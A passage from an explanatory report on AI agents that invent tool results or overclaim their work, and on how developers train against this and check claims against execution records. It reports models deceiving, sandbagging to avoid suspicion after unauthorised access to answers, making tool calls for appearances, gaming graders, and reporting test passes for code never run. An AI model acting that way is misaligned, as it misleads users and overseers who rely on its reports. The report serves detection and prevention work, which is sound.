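Developers can also train a model on examples of honesty that don't involve tools. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with two Qwen3 models that often give false answers on subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the facts.

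The training data covered subjects unrelated to the test questions. In some examples, the model answered honestly despite an instruction that encouraged it to deceive. In others, it admitted that its previous reply was deceptive. On 90 test questions about censored subjects, this training was among the three methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers. The other two changed only the prompt. None of the methods removed every false answer.

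The improvement is encouraging because it reached subjects that weren't in the training data. But a censored model can replace its false answer with a fact it has already learned. A model that has invented a timing has no real one to give, so it has to recognise that no run took place and disclose that, which the study didn't test.

Teaching models to recognise their own lies has had mixed results. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers got several models to lie in 12 settings, then trained them to report whether they had lied. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing would give 0.5. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Larger models with no such training often did better when the researchers just asked them.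 Casademunt and colleagues also got good results by asking the censored models to judge their own answers.

### Whether the gains carry over

A model that admits its browser is broken may still claim to have read files it never opened. The most detailed evidence on this kind of problem comes from research on other misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas, from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

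| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude behaving well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with Claude also explaining its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many similar dilemmas, with explanations | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice data did help with an audit, although it resembled the test much less and contained only about 3 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with 85 million in the row above it. The explanations seem to have mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match its constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

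Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need to the training tasks, misbehaviour in the dilemmas also fell substantially. By analogy, a developer who wants honest reports should probably vary the tools and tasks widely and include examples that explain why falsely claiming to have run code harms the user, though nobody has shown that this reduces invented results.

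Other results are mixed on how far alignment training generalises. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. However, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour can change which values it picks up from later training.

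The strongest positive result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. Fixes that agents choose for their results on several tests at once can therefore work beyond those tests, though the deception targeted here was not specifically about tool use.

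### Training on simulated tool results

Developers sometimes train agents with simulated tools, as Qwen did with its imitation terminals and websites. This could teach a model to write tool results itself if it is trained to reproduce the results as well as its own turns. A model trained to reproduce only its own turns learns to write calls and use the results that come back. Developers want a simulator to write tool results, but the same habit may be a problem in an assistant.

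No study seems to have directly tested how training affects invented results. The closest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues' work on teaching Claude the contents of its constitution. Models that learned the material from documents invented less when questioned about it than models that learned it from chats. They suggest that chat training can teach a model that the assistant makes up answers on the subject. Training examples in which an assistant produces tool results without running a tool might have a similar effect, but the study didn't involve tool results, and its explanation is only a hypothesis.

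A direct experiment would train copies of a model on the same tasks, varying whether the tool results were real or simulated and whether the copies were trained to reproduce the text of those results. The researchers would then break the tools and count the results each copy invented. If the count was higher only in copies trained to reproduce the results, developers could keep simulated tools and exclude their output from the text the model learns to write.

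### Refusing harmless examples

A crude grader could penalize every output block without a matching tool result. This would catch fabricated timings, but it would also penalize labelled examples that the user asked for. A model trained this way might refuse to show what a benchmark table looks like, or it might run a slow script when the user only wanted to see the layout.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. The GPT-5 deception tests count deceptive answers, so a model that refused every request for sample output could still score well on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a related problem, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", among the deceptive behaviours that the company's earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, but it doesn't attribute the problem to honesty training.

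Developers could guard against refusals by including harmless requests in the same training.

| Request | Code tool | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me what the output might look like" | Working or broken | A labelled example |
| "Run this" | Working | The real result |
| "Run this" | Broken | An admission that the script didn't run, perhaps with a labelled prediction |

A model that always refuses would fail the first two rows, and one that always produces figures would fail the last.

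### Learning to satisfy the checker

A model can also learn to satisfy a check without becoming more honest. OverclaimBench's lenient standard for counting a file as touched is fair in a test, but as a training reward it would favour printing one line from every file and then claiming to have reviewed them all. The execution record would support the coverage figure even though the model had read only one line of each file.

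Real models already do similar things. The GPT-5.4 card names another behaviour of GPT-5.1 Thinking, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model made tool calls for the sake of appearances. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

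The late o3 version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy on a test that it recognised as a test of honesty. Punishing such a model for false reports might teach it only which reports graders check. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when models were more aware of their graders.

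Developers therefore need some checks that they never use in training. If a model trained with one record check also reports honestly on different tools and tasks, as measured by a check that wasn't used in training, its improvement is more likely to be real.

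## How to check a claimed run against the record

Training can make false reports rarer, but users still need a way to check individual reports. If the harness keeps an execution record, a person or program can compare each claim with the recorded tool calls and results.

### The matching procedure

Checking a claimed run requires the agent's report, the execution record, the finished files and the version of the code each run used. The harness can store the version as a hash of the code files, which changes if anyone edits even one character.

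1. Extract each claim of an action ("I ran the tests") or a result ("48 passed"). Leave out plans, labelled examples and predictions.
2. Find the latest tool call that could support the claim. It must have run the right command on the right files. If there is none, return *no record*.
3. Confirm that the call finished and succeeded. Look at the returned content as well as the status, because a tool can return "ok" with an unreadable value. If the call never finished, return *no record*.
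4. Compare the reported value with the returned one, allowing for rounding.
5. If the claim is about the delivered code, compare its hash with the hash at the time of the run. If they differ, return *no record*.
6. Return *supported* if the run succeeded and the values match, and *contradicted* if not.

The verdict comes last because an old failure doesn't contradict a claim about newer code. The agent may have fixed the problem since.

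A value *r* reported to *d* decimal places matches the tool's output *x* if |*x* − *r*| ≤ 0.5 × 10^−*d*. For example, a reported standard deviation of 2.87 matches an output of 2.8723 because the difference, 0.0023, is below 0.005. Counts must match exactly, so 47 passing tests does not match 48. If the agent calculated a figure from several results, such as a speed-up, the checker has to repeat the calculation.

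If a complete log has no call matching the claimed run, the agent didn't do the work and overclaimed. If the log has gaps, the missing call leaves the claim unproven.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a similar procedure, in which an agent can't declare a task complete until a program has matched every required answer to a tool result. To see which steps mattered, Liu removed them one at a time. Without the comparison of values, the program accepted all 36 answers with altered values. Without the check that a result concerned the right subject and date, it accepted 12 of 36 mismatched results. Removing the check for failed calls didn't make it accept any more bad answers, because other steps caught the same cases.

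Liu's agents submit their claims in a fixed format, which makes the first step easy, but ordinary reports are prose. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) asks the model to tag each claim with the tool result it came from. Claude models did so about 92% of the time and open models about 85%. The checker treats an untagged answer as having no evidence.

### "All 48 tests pass"

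Suppose an agent fixes a bug in an online shop's discount code and reports "All 48 tests pass." This made-up record shows its last few steps.

| Step | What happened | Result | Hash of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Agent edits the discount function | Saved | a41f |
| 32 | Agent runs the test suite | "48 passed", return code 0 | a41f |
| 33 | Agent tidies the discount function | Saved | c07e |
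| 34 | Agent writes its report | – | c07e |

The checker extracts the claim and finds the run at step 32, which finished with a return code of zero. The reported and returned counts are both 48. But the code's hash has changed from a41f to c07e, so the run tested code that the user isn't getting, and the verdict is "no record".

The claim may still be true, since tidying a function often breaks nothing. The agent could have written "All 48 tests passed before my last edit", which the record supports. Running the suite again would show whether the original claim is true.

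The hash should cover the tests as well as the code they test, because an agent can also get a clean result by weakening a test. It should not cover every file in the project, because correcting a spelling mistake in the manual would then invalidate the run.

Agents sometimes vouch for code they never ran in its final form. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Four of the six unsupported reports in the building tasks contained this kind of error. By contrast, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

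A test run can also end before any test starts. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an agent whose edit broke a function that the test program needed. Neither of the two requested suites reached its tests, but the agent claimed a fix. Gao records such a result as "unknown" rather than a failure, and accepts a repair as complete only if the latest pass of each required check was on the final version of the code.

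### Result blocks that only the harness can write

A product can make much of this checking unnecessary by preventing the model from typing results itself. The model writes a reference to a tool result, and the harness inserts a block containing the command, the output and the time of the run. This takes little extra work, since the harness already has the information. The block must have a form the model can't imitate, unlike the text markers in TechNewsWorld's account.

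Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a valid log can be attached to a claim it doesn't support. Their receipts therefore tie each claim to its exact place in the answer and to the steps that produced it. In the shop example, the harness could mark the block from step 32 as out of date as soon as the agent edits the code.

### Signed records

If someone might alter the log, the harness can sign each entry by combining it with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone who edits the entry without the key can't produce a matching code, so a later check exposes the change. If each entry also contains the hash of the one before, removing an entry from the middle leaves the next entry with a hash that doesn't match.

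Checking and recording runs usually adds little computing time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, measured 0.021% of the model's running time, plus 9.9 KB of storage per transaction. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), recording added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, which was 66% of the time for a minimal task but 4.4% for large batches.

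A log's completeness is harder to prove. The ATI log reveals edited entries but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing records how long the log should be. Zhu and Chang solve this by signing a list of planned transactions before any of them starts. When they withheld the last of 30 records, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the checker returned "inconclusive" because the list showed that one was missing. A coding harness could similarly log the start of every test run, so that a missing result could be detected.

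A signed record can still be false. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, notes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. This matters most when the company that runs the agent also keeps the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made tampering detectable.

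Some systems instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an answer. Basu argues that they are a poor fit here because they take minutes per query and because a model can run exactly as intended and still produce a false claim.

### Independent reruns

A rerun gives the most direct evidence about a result, because someone other than the agent runs the code. Rerunning 48 tests may take seconds, but a long experiment can take as long to rerun as it did the first time.

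The person or program doing the rerun should test what the agent delivered. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a second model to do this. The model must run its own checks on the deliverable and may not rebuild the logic itself, since it could then repeat the agent's mistake. It can mark a requirement as met only after one of those checks has demonstrated it.

A failed rerun doesn't prove fabrication. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, 2026) lists ordinary reasons why published analyses fail to rerun even when the code and data are available, such as missing software, wrong file paths and mismatched versions. Replaying a recorded session is also difficult. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system could replay the model's recorded responses but not the tools' responses, so only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end.

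### How accurate the checkers are

Three of these systems have published error rates. Basu's system compares an agent's answer with signed records of its tool calls. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a checker in which one AI model gathers evidence and a separate step verifies it against the log and the final state of the files.

| System | Test | Faults caught | False alarms | Added cost |
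|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | 1,800 answers, two-thirds with a planted error | 91% | 4% | 12 milliseconds per answer |
| Sanayei and colleagues | 637 runs with a planted fault, each paired with a clean run | 97% | 2% | $0.21 and 30 seconds per run |
| Liu | 288 cases with a planted fault and 36 clean ones | 100% | 0% | $0.0025 and 2.3 seconds per task, from a second experiment |

Liu's perfect score comes from made-up tasks with exact answers, and the faults closely match the checker's rules. Basu's system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 78.4% of invented sources, which it has to look up online.

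The log makes a large difference. In Sanayei and colleagues' test, a rival checker called Gandalf caught 52% of the faults and raised false alarms on 43% of the clean runs when it had the final files but not the log. With the log, it caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. But when an agent's attempt to save something had silently failed, Gandalf still flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even with the log. Sauron caught these failures by comparing the log with the files.

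All of these faults were planted. On a collection of real agent errors, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol located 73% of the marked errors in general assistant tasks and 43% in coding tasks. It identified both the location and the kind of error for 44% of those in assistant tasks and 10% in coding tasks. Many of the 21 kinds of error don't involve false reports, so these figures don't measure how often it would miss an invented result.

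Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested a way to look for missing evidence that doesn't require the right answer. The model, Qwen3-32B, had to decide whether a table established that one candidate qualified. One field was blank, and a single tool call would have filled it. The checking program tries every possible value in the blank. If different values lead to different answers, the model needs the lookup to give a definite answer.

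In 64 such cases, the model gave 21 definite answers without evidence. Ten were wrong and eleven happened to be right. The program requested the 21 lookups. Once it had the missing values, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones.

In a larger experiment, 33 of 512 first responses contained an unsupported claim. The model withdrew the claim in all 33 cases when given a value that undermined it, but changed none when the reply had the same format and no value. A checker should therefore fetch the missing evidence, since another turn without it may not change the claim. Bronder used small artificial puzzles, and a second model, Gemma 4, always made the call, so the 6% rate may not apply elsewhere.

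### Why many flags are wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose an agent fabricates 5% of its 1,000 claims, and the checker catches 90% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims.

- Of the 50 fabricated claims, it flags 45.
- Of the 950 honest claims, it flags 19.

That makes 64 flags, of which 45, or 70%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of claims is fabricated, the checker catches a share *c* of them, and it flags a share *f* of honest claims, the share of flags that are right is

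*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same checker gives very different results as *p* changes.

| Share of claims fabricated | Right flags per 1,000 claims | Wrong flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 1% | 9 | About 20 | 31% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | About 20 | 4% |

Both ends of this range are realistic. Using a broad standard, Yang and colleagues judged about a fifth of the claims in coding reports unfaithful. Soni found invented details on at most 2.4% of questions when tools worked properly.

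Benchmarks can hide how often flags are wrong because so many of their answers contain errors. On Basu's test, where two-thirds of the answers had a planted error, about 98% of the flags would be right. If only 5% of answers had an error, 54% of the flags would be right, given the same detection and false alarm rates.

A flag therefore justifies a second look but doesn't prove dishonesty. Rerunning the 64 flagged claims takes much less work than rerunning all 1,000. It would clear most of the 19 honest ones but wouldn't find the five fabrications that the checker missed. A second AI judge reading the same log would help less than a rerun, since it may misread the same sentence in the same way. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with human graders on another test, and all but three were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed.

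### What a true record cannot show

The robot script shown earlier, which generated random success rates around 85%, would pass every step of the matching procedure, and so would a script that prints a hard-coded score. Chen and colleagues found many such values in AI-written papers.

Tests can similarly pass without contacting the outside service they appear to use. Programmers often replace the service with a *mock*, which returns a fixed reply, so that tests run quickly and don't charge real credit cards.

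```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def pay(service, amount):
    return service.charge(amount)["status"]

def test_pay():
    service = Mock()
    service.charge.return_value = {"status": "paid"}
    assert pay(service, 4000) == "paid"
```

This test shows that the function reads the reply correctly. It would still pass if the real payment service were offline or had renamed "status" to "state". A passing result therefore supports the claim "the payment test passes" but not "payments work".

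Coding agents seem to use mocks more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They didn't judge whether each mock was needed, so most of them may be reasonable.

Even a sensible mock can mislead. Gao describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back before displaying it, and a "flush" command sends it on at once. One flush command in Django did nothing. The project's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a mock of the output had received a flush.

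Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but left the command itself broken. The test passed on the final code because the writes had triggered the mock. When Gao cleared the mock's recorded calls after the first write and then gave the command, the mock recorded no flush. The change also made the code crash on outputs that don't support flushing, which the original code had handled.

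### Three checks for a hollow run

A reader can look at the code, trace the data, or change an input and see what happens.

| Problem | In the code | In the data trail | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded figure | A result typed in as a number | No calculation leads to the figure | Much worse input data gives the same figure |
| Random numbers replace a dataset | A random function where the script should load a file | No download, or a file with the wrong number of rows | The script still works after the reader removes the data file |
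| Mock replaces a service | Words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" | The service's own log shows no request | The test still passes with the service switched off |

An AI model can do some of the work of reading the record. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce social science results, and GPT-5.4-mini then searched their scripts for hard-coded results, meaning printed numbers that weren't calculated from the dataset. It classified 293 runs as clean and flagged 42. The flagged runs scored slightly worse on average, so hard-coding didn't appear to help them.

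Tracing data means following a number back to its source, such as an instrument file or a public download. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) recommends that physicists share all their primary data. A real experiment can produce thousands of files over months of work, and these are much harder to fake consistently than one graph. The paper predicts a continuing race between software that detects AI-made data and software that makes it.

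Changing an input works best when the reader knows what should happen. If someone disables the simulated robot's motors, its success rate should fall to zero, but the placeholder script would still print about 85%. A small change is less useful because the script's random numbers vary from run to run, and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of the change. To check a test suite in the same way, the reader can break the code on purpose. If the discount function charges everyone double and all 48 tests still pass, the suite isn't testing the discount.

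### What a user, a developer and a journal can do

| Who | Can usually see | Practical checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single user | The report, the files and perhaps the log | Find the last run after the last edit, rerun one command, change one input | Time and skill |
| Product developer | The complete log and every version of the code | Match every claim, insert results automatically, ask for a rerun after a flag | Hollow runs, and false alarms at scale |
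| Journal | The paper and whatever the authors submit | Require code, data and logs, then rerun selected results | No independent log of the original work |

A user can check the most important claim in a few minutes. For the shop's discount code, that means running the 48 tests and trying one purchase.

Developers can do the most, because they control the harness. They can store a hash with each run and refuse to display "all tests pass" beside code that no run has tested. In Liu's second experiment, an agent with such a gate stopped early with an unsupported answer in none of 66 attempts, compared with 40 of 66 for an existing controller. The gated agent also finished slightly more tasks properly.

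Developers can also give the agent a way to report that it couldn't verify its work. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents could ask a person for help when they were blocked. Nearly all of these requests named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A required field for the last successful test and the code version would show when such details are missing.

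Journals usually see the work only after it ends, and authors could have edited an unsigned log. Reading the paper alone isn't a strong check either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters inserted into manuscripts. It also describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

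Full reruns are laborious. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists the steps: set up the software, run the scripts, fix failures, and compare the output with the paper, whose results may be spread over many tables and figures. A journal could start with a less laborious automatic screen like the one in *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026). That screen flags problems in the submitted code and data before formal review, but it doesn't establish that the results reproduce.

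The journal could then rerun a random sample of results. If five of a paper's 50 numbers are fabricated, a random sample of ten has a 69% chance of including at least one of them. Because authors don't know which ten the journal will choose, they have a reason to keep evidence for all 50.
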